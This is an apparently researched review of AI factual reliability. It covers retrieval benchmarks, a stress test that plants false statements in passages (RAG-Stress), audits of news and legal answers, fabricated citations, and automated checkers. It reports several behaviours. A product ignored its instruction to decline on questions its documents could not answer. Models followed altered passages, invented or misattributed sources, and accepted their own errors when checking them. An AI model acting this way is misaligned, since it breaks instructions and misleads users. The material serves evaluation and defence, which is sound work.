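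The unanswerable Minecraft questions in *DeclineCraft* concerned facts the models could not have learned, so they tested whether a model would make up an answer. Canaries concern public facts, which a model may well have learned. A correct answer to a canary is the clearest sign of leakage, because the answer is not in the documents.

In August 2026, Do Rosario and colleagues asked each product every question three times, with the models' reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

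| Product (model) | Right, all questions | Declined | Right when it answered | Canaries answered | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4) | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 | 6 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3 Flash) | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 | 33 |
| CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 | 6 |

A buyer who went by overall accuracy would choose Gemini's product, which answered nearly every canary. Its 33 correct canary answers raised its accuracy by about a percentage point. Across the three products, 61% of canary answers were correct, compared with 97 to 98% of answers overall.

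OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's products differed by about one question, and eighteen questions are too few to rank them. The gap between Gemini's product and the other two is far too large to be chance. CustomGPT.ai employs Do Rosario and colleagues, so its product's low canary count needs some scrutiny. Three models from different developers graded the answers with the product names hidden, and the logs are public. The set-up was also flawed in a way that hurt CustomGPT.ai's product, because only the other two had instructions to decline when the documents lacked the answer. Gemini's product still answered 53 of 54 canaries.

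Do Rosario and colleagues conclude that the products differ mainly in what they do when the search finds little. Of CustomGPT.ai's 289 refusals on ordinary questions, 258 came after its search returned no sources. Gemini's search nearly always returned passages, and the product answered regardless of what they contained.

That explains the canaries better than it explains ordinary mistakes. Outside the canaries, CustomGPT.ai's product gave 64 wrong answers and Gemini's gave 70, out of about 3,000 each, and nearly all of the wrong answers came with retrieved sources. Either the passages did not clearly answer the question or the model misread them. In pilot runs, the retrieved text contained the right answer in a third of the cases where CustomGPT.ai's product failed.

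The researchers expect leakage to do more damage in private collections, such as contracts or medical records, because a model's memory holds nothing correct about them. They did not test this, but it seems likely. With no documents and its reasoning off, GPT-5.4 declined only 16% of the questions and got more than half of them wrong, so it often guessed.

### Following a false document

A model that never answered from memory would repeat every mistake in its documents. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models repeat such mistakes even when they had the right answer without documents. They first asked each model the questions without documents and kept the ones it got right. Then they gave it passages in which they had changed one statement to support a false answer, for example by replacing *Tomb Raider* with *Uncharted*. The misleading rate is the share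 of the kept questions on which the model switched to the false answer.

Zhou and colleagues gave the models two sets of instructions. The strict set was to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. The soft set allowed the models to prefer their own knowledge when the documents contradicted well-known facts. The researchers also placed the altered statement at the beginning, middle or end of its passage. The table gives misleading rates averaged over the three positions, for trivia questions and for questions from US medical licensing exams.

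| Systems | Trivia, strict | Trivia, soft | Medical, strict | Medical, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven hosted models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% | 24.0% | 11.1% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Four models trained by reinforcement learning to search | 48.0% | 37.6% | 49.9% | 40.1% |

Strict instructions made all fifteen systems follow false passages more often, on these questions and on three other sets. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rates on trivia, about 16% under strict instructions and 6% under soft ones. The models trained to search followed false passages most often, and soft instructions helped them least, though they also differ from the others in ways besides training. The position of the false statement mattered less: on trivia with strict instructions, the average rate was 37.0% when it came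 at the end of the passage and 30.3% when it came in the middle.

The strict figures are not ordinary failure rates, because a model that switched to the false answer was following its instructions. GPT-5.6 switched on only a fifth of the trivia questions. On most of the others it presumably kept the true answer, probably from memory, although unaltered passages in the same input may have helped. So strict instructions do not stop leakage even in a strong model. Leakage protected the user from a false document here, but in the metformin example it would mislead the staff.

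### What a citation adds

When a model puts a link after a sentence, it implies that the linked page supports the sentence. Whether the page does so is a separate question from whether the sentence is true. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, includes an example. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini attributed much of its answer to a Radio France programme but linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. The programme existed, but it was satire, and Gemini reported it as fact and misquoted it.

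A program can check whether a link opens, but a person or a model has to read the page to judge whether it supports the sentence citing it. On the research questions in *HalluHard*, unsupported content remained far more common than faulty references even when the models could search the web.

Medical answers show the same pattern. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, built SourceCheckup, a tool that splits an answer into statements and uses a language model to check each one against the pages the answer cites. They tested seven models on 800 medical questions, which produced about 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited pages did not support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported,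 and nearly half of the answers contained at least one. The tool's verdicts matched those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time. More than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported, so unless the answers were very short, the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of them. A reader who checks one link and finds that it supports its statement therefore has some reason, though no guarantee, to trust the other links in that answer. The check gives little evidence about other answers.

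SourceCheckup measures whether sources support an answer, not whether the answer is true. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* describes a February 2025 audit of the content of five chatbots' answers. Half the answers had problems, but the researchers chose health topics where misinformation is common, so the rate for everyday medical questions is probably lower. Both studies tested models that their developers have since replaced.

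### Legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal products that search cases and statutes before answering. In the spring of 2024, they put about 200 questions they had written to the products and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support what it said.

LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and gave a correct, properly supported answer to 65%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% and got 42% right. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, so its low rate came largely from not answering. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43%. Searching a legal database therefore removed between a quarter and three-fifths of the hallucinations, depending on the product.

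A legal answer can cite real cases and still be wrong, because courts overturn earlier decisions. When the researchers asked which standard US courts apply to abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. LexisNexis had advertised its linked citations as free of hallucination, which may be accurate if it means only that the linked cases exist.

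The figures describe products from 2024 and may be out of date. The nearest later evidence is the legal part of *HalluHard*, where GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 still hallucinated on about a third of claims with web search. This suggests that newer models haven't eliminated the problem, but both are general models searching the open web, so the results don't show whether the specialised products have improved.

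### News answers, 2024 to 2026

The EBU and BBC study is much larger. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 shared news questions, in 14 languages. In every question, each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own sources where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a slant that the source lacks). According to the German broadcaster DW, which took part, the journalists did not know which assistant had written which answer.

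They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Most news reports repeated this figure. It counts sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies, so it isn't an error rate, though people often read it as one. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers. Sourcing problems, which include giving no source at all, were the most common and affected 31%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant issue would have been about 34%.

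The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. And a question that asks for one outlet's material is harder to source well than an open one. But the differences between questions are informative and have little to do with the broadcasters' interest. Excluding sourcing problems, graders found significant issues in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing, and in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Of all 3,113 questions, including some that individual broadcasters added, the assistants refused only 17.

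The BBC had already run a first round in December 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, 45 BBC journalists graded answers to 100 questions and found significant issues in 51% of the answers. In 2025 the BBC's own share was 37%. Changes in the questions and product versions may explain part of the drop, but this comparison is the closest thing to a repeat audit here.

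Other groups ran audits in 2026 with different questions and standards. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in about 30% of answers, with rates of 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. The test used more than 3,100 questions, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The graders were AI models that Forum AI had calibrated against human experts. A single wrong date counted as an error, so the 30% can't be compared with the EBU's 20%, which covers only serious problems.

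Forum AI also found that the chatbots cited state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT or China's *Global Times*, in 35% of answers on foreign policy, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Such an answer can follow and cite its source accurately and still pass on propaganda.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has repeatedly tested chatbots by asking them about false claims spreading online. Desmarais (2025), in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, reported that ten chatbots gave false information in one out of three answers. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for eleven chatbots at a little over 28% in January 2026. The company uses new claims each time, and used only ten in the latest round, so the drop may not reflect any improvement. It also picks topics on which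 false pages are easy to find, so the test measures how chatbots handle bad sources rather than how they perform in ordinary use. Chatbots did "surprisingly well" on a later test with 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

The British charity Full Fact asked language models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers marked the answers by hand. Many were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. The recurring faults were presenting old information as current and presenting rules from one part of the UK as applying to all four nations. A model could make either error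 even with a genuine page supporting its answer, if the page was for the wrong year or country.

Some answers also changed from day to day, which auditors would miss if they asked each question only once. Publishing a correction does not always fix an answer. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, and some gave misinformation even after Full Fact had published its fact checks.

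### When to follow the documents

A model that strictly follows its sources repeats their errors and discards correct knowledge when they don't cover the question. If Gemini's product had declined every canary, it would have avoided 20 wrong answers but lost 33 right ones.

*RAG-Stress* gives some evidence that strict instructions have little benefit. When the passages were true, average accuracy on trivia was nearly the same under strict and soft instructions. Zhou and colleagues examined this more closely with 500 questions and two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Strict instructions raised the misleading rate from 50.5 to 64.5% for Llama and from 54.2 to 63.8% for Qwen, but did not make the models noticeably easier to correct. On questions the models had got wrong from memory, a true passage led them to the right answer about 70 to 73% of the time under either instruction.

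However, these were trivia questions, whose answers rarely change. Soft instructions are riskier when the answer has changed since the model's training, as with who holds an office, because the model may reject a correct new document in favour of an outdated memory. *RAG-Stress* was not designed to test this risk.

Whether a model should follow its documents or its memory depends on which is more often right when the two disagree. Suppose that on some kind of question the documents are right 99% of the time and the model's memory 80%, and that their mistakes are independent. Then only the documents are right in 19.8% of cases and only memory is right in 0.8%, so when they disagree, the documents are right about 25 times as often. If the documents are right only 70% of the time, as might happen with a rumour on the open web, those figures become 14% and 24%, and memory is the better guide.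 Better documents strengthen the case for following them. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims, in which carefully selected evidence improved the models' verdicts.

Strict adherence to sources suits questions about private or recent facts, because the model's memory contains little about them. It also suits tasks that are about the document itself, such as summarising a patient's record or reviewing a contract. If a record wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, a summary that silently omits it hides an error the doctor needs to see, even though the omission brings the summary closer to the truth. Looser adherence suits general questions answered from the open web, especially in fields like medicine, where the model has already learned the established facts and anyone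 can publish a false page.

A developer doesn't always have to choose between following the documents and using the model's own knowledge. *RAG-Stress* required one short answer with no explanation, so the models had no way to report a conflict. An assistant in real use could say that the guidelines give no starting dose for metformin and that 500 mg is common elsewhere. This would give the user the correct information without presenting it as the hospital's rule. But the model first has to notice that the documents don't contain the answer and then act on it. Gemini's product was instructed to decline in such cases and did so once in 54 attempts.

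## Checking an output against its input

Gemini's product relied on the model alone to follow its instruction to decline. A procedural check is a fixed step that a program or a person applies to every output, however confident the model was. It compares the output with a source, a calculation or a database and flags whatever doesn't match. Even the newest models need such checks when the source is included in their input. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard for document summaries, on which the newest models of four leading developers hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

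Asking a model whether it is sure does not count as a procedural check, because the reply comes from the same weights as the answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates failing to produce a fact from failing to recognise one. A model that names London as the capital of France has failed to produce the fact, and if it then accepts the sentence "The capital of France is London", it has also failed to recognise it. A model can fail in one way without the other, so asking sometimes helps. But tuned models are often confident in their wrong answers, which also makes comparing repeated samples less likely to reveal errors. A high score for self-checking can also mislead. If nine answers in ten are right, a model that always replies "yes, I'm sure" scores 90% without catching any errors.

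### Quotations, figures and names

The most mechanical check is a search for quoted words. A program takes everything between quotation marks, standardizes spacing and punctuation, and looks for the same characters in the source. If they aren't there, the output has misquoted the source. The search does not detect whether the output credits the words to the wrong person or leaves out a sentence that reverses their meaning. Hobbs and Hinson note that in September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a US appeals court, proposed requiring a person to verify the quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. A program with the text of the cases could do much of the work on quotations in seconds.

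Checking figures requires a calculation. For the nursing handover notes, a program could average the temperatures in the record and compare the result with the model's 37.1 degrees. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, which checks financial claims this way. It takes the underlying numbers from company filings and passes the claim to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

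Recomputing works well when the program knows which figures belong in the calculation. Just comparing the numbers in a claim with those in its source is much cruder. Hobbs and Hinson's checker includes a rule that does this, and in a test on 29,320 claims the rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. The rule could reject a fair summary that rounds a figure or adds two together.

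*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that picks out each name, number and noun phrase in an answer, finds its best match in the retrieved passages, and scores that match. Names score well if the words match or have similar meanings. The score for numbers is the count of numbers found in both texts divided by the count found in at least one. For example, suppose an answer says that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source mentions only the 15 years. Applied to the whole sentence, the score would be 1/2, because 15 is in both texts and 26 is only in the answer. The method then removes the best-matching passage, or changes details such as punctuation, and treats a match that disappears as suspect.

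A sentence can get the facts wrong even if every name and date in it appears in the source. For example, it might swap the winner and loser of a match, which a checker can catch only by reading the sentence.

### Invented references

A program can check whether a cited document exists by searching for its title in a library catalogue or scholarly index. Aljamaan (2024) asked six early chatbots for medical sources, and 169 of the 500 references they gave had a made-up title.

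*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit in *The Lancet* that searched about 2.5 million published biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. The timing suggests that language models wrote many of these references, but the audit could not show that models wrote them all, because paper mills (businesses that sell fake studies) also invent references.

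Consulting firms have also published fabricated citations. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited fake studies under the names of real researchers. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* describes fabricated citations and footnotes in several PwC reports.

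The KPMG case is documented in the most detail. In October 2025 the firm published a report on how companies use AI agents. It withdrew the report after UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London said the report had described their AI systems incorrectly, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* (2026). GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* checked the report's 45 references and found that only five accurately cited a real source. Another 28 cited real sources but with paraphrased titles or other false details, and the remaining 12 were too vague or garbled to trace. GPTZero has a commercial interest because it sells a citation checker, but it published its verdict on every reference, so readers can check them.

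Searching for the 45 titles would have taken an afternoon at most, and it would have found so few exact matches that KPMG would have had good reason to examine the whole report. But a title search would not have found every error. Of the five real sources with accurate references, only one fully supported the claim attached to it. Of the 33 sources GPTZero could identify, 14 did not support the claim. One of those 14 used "agents" to mean human staff.

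Automatic lookups also raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr ran five free tools on 104 references, 33 of which had a fault such as an invented title, a wrong author or a dead identifier.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

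RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged half of the sound ones. Badalova and Mayr attribute these mistakes partly to the databases, which don't list every publication, and partly to errors in extracting references from PDF files.

Errors in extracting references can greatly inflate a study's count of fabricated ones. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same paper, which reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers could not be traced. The original program read the references from PDF text, where missing spaces and stray characters broke genuine identifiers. İlter then read them from the papers' source files, checked the doubtful entries by hand, and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. *Testing Our Foundations* (Arnold, Camp and colleagues, 2026) likewise confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious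 references in computing education papers as fabricated.

The few actual fabrications can be hard to spot. Nine of İlter's 13 fabrications combined parts of real publications, for instance by attaching invented authors and an altered title to a real work. Two of the nine had the correct identifier for the paper they distorted, so looking it up would have seemed to confirm them. An automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine. A person therefore has to open the record and compare the title, authors and venue, which is practical for one report's reference list but not for millions of papers.

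### From a sentence to a verdict

The least mechanical check is to judge whether a passage supports a claim. Suppose the summary of the diabetic patient reads: "She has type 2 diabetes and takes metformin. She started it in March." A checker first splits this into three claims. It then replaces the pronouns so that each claim makes sense by itself. The last becomes "The patient started metformin in March." Finally, it searches the record for relevant passages and decides whether they support each claim.

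FActScore (2023) popularized this procedure for testing biographies. It splits a biography into claims and calculates the share that a reference page supports. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) points out that FActScore fails when the evidence is on a different page, and that it can't judge a claim about "the film" without knowing which film. SAFE (2024) rewrites each claim to stand alone, drops the irrelevant ones and checks the rest with Google searches. It is slow and expensive because long answers can contain hundreds of claims and each goes through several steps. MiniCheck (2024), a small model trained on synthetic examples, made the final step, judging whether a document supports a claim, much cheaper. Hobbs and Hinson report that it matches GPT-4 at this task.

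*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) applied the whole procedure to hospital records. The system splits both the summary and the patient's notes into short statements. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 from the notes, and Llama 3.1 70B labels the summary's statement as supported, not supported (contradicted or only partly supported) or not addressed. One summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a breathing tube. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure, so the statement was labelled "not supported". The same summary mentioned vomiting, which did not appear in the retrieved notes, so that statement was labelled "not addressed". A doctor would treat the two differently, because a statement that the notes don't address may be new and correct information.

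Splitting can create errors. Another summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and a heart ultrasound, and reported that they showed no sign of several conditions, one of which was an infection around the eyes. The system extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no eye infection, which makes no medical sense. *SoK* reports mixed evidence on whether splitting improves checking. It seems to help when an otherwise accurate paragraph contains one wrong detail. On a set of news summaries, Hobbs and Hinson's checker correctly judged 15 that one of its component models got wrong, eight of them because it read one sentence at a time.

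The final judgement fails in fairly predictable ways. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) categorises the mistakes of a small, one-billion-parameter checker. The checker accepted claims that merely shared words with the document, failed to combine evidence from several sentences, and confused negations and dates. It also rejected claims because a minor detail lacked explicit support. Larger checkers presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but Hobbs and Hinson found the last kind in theirs too.

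To test VeriFact, three clinicians judged each of 13,290 statements about 100 patients. The work took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. At that speed, a clinician would take about two hours to check a summary of 50 claims. For model-written summaries, VeriFact's verdicts matched the final human labels on 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. The clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences.

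Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better at this than the average clinician, but the comparison favours VeriFact. The final labels are mostly majority votes, which reduce the effect of individual mistakes, so a typical clinician would also agree with them more often than with another clinician. Most of the statements were also supported, so a checker that passed everything would be right about most of them. The human labels are least certain for statements that may be unsupported, which are the most important ones to label correctly. When at least one clinician marked a statement in a model-written summary "not supported", pairs of the three clinicians agreed only about a third of the time on average.

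### How many errors a checker catches

Balanced accuracy prevents a checker from scoring well by passing every claim. It averages the share of supported claims the checker passes and the share of unsupported claims it catches, so a checker that passes everything scores 50%.

The public leaderboard LLM-AggreFact uses this measure on eleven sets of human-labelled claims. In November 2026 its top entry, at 79.5%, was nimble-v4-max, a model that answers closed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. GauntletScore, Hobbs and Hinson's product, also scored 79.5%. It puts questions about each claim to models from three companies and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. GauntletScore's results ranged from 60% on one set, not far above chance, to 91% on another. *InFi-Check* (2026), a checker that also labels the type of error, scores 83.7% on six sets, but on a different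 measure, so the figures aren't comparable.

Suppose a summary contains 50 claims, two of which (4%) are unsupported. A checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the supported ones. On average, it flags four claims, 1.6 correctly and 2.4 wrongly, so most of its flags are wrong despite the low false-alarm rate. It also misses 0.4 errors, so if someone corrects every error it catches, 0.8% of the claims are still unsupported.

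Real checkers raise false alarms more often. For the same summary, the table uses the average rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured for GauntletScore and for one of its component models alone.

| Checker | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example (catches 80%, wrongly flags 5%) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 40% | 0.8% |
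| GauntletScore (77%, 18%) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 15% | 0.9% |
| One component model (67%, 11%) | 1.3 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 20% | 1.3% |

The component model has a slightly lower balanced accuracy, but someone who must read every flag might prefer it because it raises about 40% fewer false alarms. Someone who cares only about missed errors would choose GauntletScore. All three checkers would save time. At the speed in Chung and colleagues' study, a clinician would take about ten minutes to read four flags and about 25 minutes to read GauntletScore's ten, compared with two hours for the full summary. But people who see mostly false alarms may stop reading the flags carefully.

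### Deleting, rewriting or escalating

The residual rate of 0.8% assumes every correction is right. If a model rewrites all four flagged claims and one rewrite in ten is unsupported, that adds 0.4 errors and doubles the residual rate to 1.6%. Deleting the four claims adds no errors but discards 2.4 good claims. A third option is to escalate flagged or uncertain claims to a stronger model or a person. Hobbs and Hinson cite a test by Do Rosario and Atef in which a cheap checker passed only its uncertain claims to a more expensive model. This changed the cost more than the accuracy, because the two models were about equally accurate.

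*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, August 2026) compared three kinds of repair. The study started with 2,700 answers in which people had already marked the unsupported passages. A detector flagged 916 answers, of which 740 contained unsupported content. It missed another 203 faulty answers, which therefore went unrepaired.

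A program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims. A verifier model, Qwen-2.5-32B, then answered yes or no to whether the source supported each claim, and the pipeline repaired every claim for which the probability of "yes" was below one half. The sentence about the arrest on March 26 comes from this study. Deletion removed the whole sentence, including the possible 15-year prison term, which the source supported. Replacement used the source's own words, "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." Rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

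Before accepting a replacement or a rewrite, the pipeline checked it for names, numbers and dates that did not appear in the source and ran the verifier on it again. If a rewrite failed, the pipeline tried a replacement, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim. Even in the rewriting condition, it deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 flagged claims and accepted 913 rewrites.

Three models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained anything unsupported. The last three columns show, for each judge, the percentage-point drop in the share of answers it considered hallucinated.

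| Repair | Claims kept | Qwen-2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62.0% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but the improvement from rewriting was 28 points according to one and 1.5 according to another. Gemma could show very little improvement because it labeled nearly every answer hallucinated, including 98% of those in which people had found no fault. Qwen and Llama were also poor judges, labeling only 26% and 22% of these fault-free answers as clean. The measure is also strict, since an answer with four unsupported claims still counts as hallucinated after the pipeline has fixed three.

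None of the percentages therefore reliably estimates how many errors the repairs removed. The ranking is more believable, but it may partly reflect length, because a judge has less to object to in an answer with fewer claims. An empty answer would get a perfect score. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not test whether the repaired answers were still useful. In one case, the pipeline replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu, and this counted as a success on the measure of retained content.

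The verifier was part of the problem because it flagged too much. Judged against human annotations, it caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of its flags were correct. As a result, the pipeline edited 83.5% of the clean answers. Some of those edits may have removed errors the annotators had missed, but many probably damaged good answers.

### When the writer and the checker share blind spots

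The repair study's largest improvement was measured with Qwen as the judge, and Qwen was also the verifier. The pipeline removed whatever Qwen had rejected, so Qwen would be expected to rate the result favourably. The F-DPO experiment had a similar circularity, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the outcome. However, Qwen may also have been better at detecting real improvements, since it agreed with the human labels more often than the other judges did. The study can't separate these two explanations.

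A cleaner test is to show a model wrong answers from several models without naming the source. *Verification Mirage* (2026) did this with six models and five sets of questions about medical images. Some models accept almost any answer, and some write wrong answers that the other models tend to accept, so the analysis adjusted for both. The models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. Because the source was hidden, this is probably because a model repeats its errors when it checks, and not because it favors its own work. The effect may be weaker in checks against a document, where the checker has the evidence in front of it. VeriFact used one model to write the summaries, split them and judge them, and Chung and colleagues did not test a different judge.

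A second checker helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. In the 50-claim example, adding a second checker that also catches 80% of errors would cut the missed errors from 0.4 to 0.08 if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If it misses exactly the same errors, the number stays at 0.4. Models from different companies work better together than two copies of the same model, but they are trained on similar text and may still make the same mistakes.

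A checker can also catch fewer errors when a stronger model wrote the text. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as writers with 15 as checkers and found that the writer's ability strongly affected how many wrong answers the checkers caught. Text from weak models often contains contradictions, which are easy to notice, while a strong model's mistakes tend to read well. A catch rate measured on an older model's text may therefore overstate how many errors the checker will catch in a newer model's text.

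Models may also differ in the kinds of errors they make. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scored answers by how closely their sentences resembled the retrieved passages. Sound answers scored higher than hallucinated ones for the Llama-2 models, but lower for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B. One of GPT-4's hallucinated answers got a perfect score because it closely followed the wording of the passages. The GPT-4 result is based on only about half a dozen hallucinated answers, and all these models are old, so the study supports little more than testing a checker on the model it will check.

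### Errors outside the individual claims

A check that starts from the claims in an output can't find what the output leaves out. Chung and colleagues describe this limitation in VeriFact. It is serious because clinicians have found more omissions than inventions in medical summaries. Asking a model to look for omissions directly works less well than asking it to look for false statements, because the model has to know what the output should have included. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models detected 30 to 68% of missing steps in written reasoning, compared with 70 to 94% of contradictions and 50 to 88% of hallucinations.

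A developer can run the check in the other direction, by listing the important facts in the source and looking for each one in the output. A program can then search for omissions, but someone has to decide which facts are important. For a hospital summary, a fixed list might include allergies, current medicines and pending test results. To catch the transplant assessment that one summary left out, the developer would need to add it to the list or use a model good enough to recognise its importance.

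Checking an output against its input doesn't catch errors in the input. VeriFact treats everything in the patient's record as true, so it would confirm a penicillin allergy that was recorded by mistake. Adding a correction may not be enough, because the older note stays in the record and the search can still retrieve it. Comparing notes by date would reveal some of these conflicts, but not an error that later notes have copied.

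Finally, a set of true claims can mislead. Suppose a record shows that a patient developed a rash on Monday and started an antibiotic on Tuesday. A summary that reads "The patient started an antibiotic. She developed a rash" contains two supported claims, but their order would lead most doctors to suspect an allergic reaction. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a benchmark of such texts, made by rearranging true statements about television episodes and books so that they tell a different story. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) notes that when a discussion between models drops caveats or counterevidence, the remaining facts can also mislead, even if there are many of them. A claim-by-claim check also doesn't detect when a supported claim is irrelevant to the question.

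A checker can catch some of these cases by comparing whole paragraphs with the source, including the order of events and any stated causes. But neither sentence states the false idea about the rash, which the reader infers. *SoK* acknowledges this as a limit on formal checking, because proving that a text follows from its source does not show what people will conclude from it. Someone who knows how doctors interpret such a summary still has to review it.

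## Restricting answers to a controlled vocabulary

Free text is hard to check because a false or misleading passage can take almost any form, but some tasks don't need free text. For example, a billing system needs one code for the main diagnosis. The 2026 release of ICD-10-CM, the US version of ICD-10, has 74,719 codes (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026, *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*). A program can look up an answer in a list of that size almost instantly, and it can also stop the model from writing anything that isn't on the list.

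An entry in a controlled vocabulary usually has an identifier as well as a name. The GND, the authority file that German-speaking libraries share, contains more than 200,000 subject headings. According to *NBF at SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025), each has a permanent identifier, a preferred German label, links to broader, narrower and related subjects, and sometimes alternative labels. Biologists have similar lists. The gene BRCA1 has the identifier HGNC:1100, and in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of symptoms and traits, seizures have the identifier HP:0001250 whichever word a doctor used for them.

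Restricting a model to such a list guarantees that its answer exists, but not that it is right. HP:0001251 differs from the code for seizures by one digit, but it means ataxia, or poor coordination. Checking that the code exists would not catch the error. Xu and Bouyarmane had six models choose labels for short texts. With the restriction, every answer was a valid label, but many were still wrong. For example, gpt-oss-20b correctly labeled the purpose of a bank customer's question 81% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B only 25%.

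### Lookup, mapping and blocking

The simplest way to enforce a list is to let the model answer and then check whether the answer is on the list. If it isn't, the program can ask the model again, pass the case to a person or leave the field blank. This works with any model, and a rejection is a useful sign that the model may not have learned the code. But it can be slow. D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 5*, used GPT-4o to pick GND subjects for library records. For some records its output broke the required format or contained malformed codes, so they had to run it repeatedly to get usable results.

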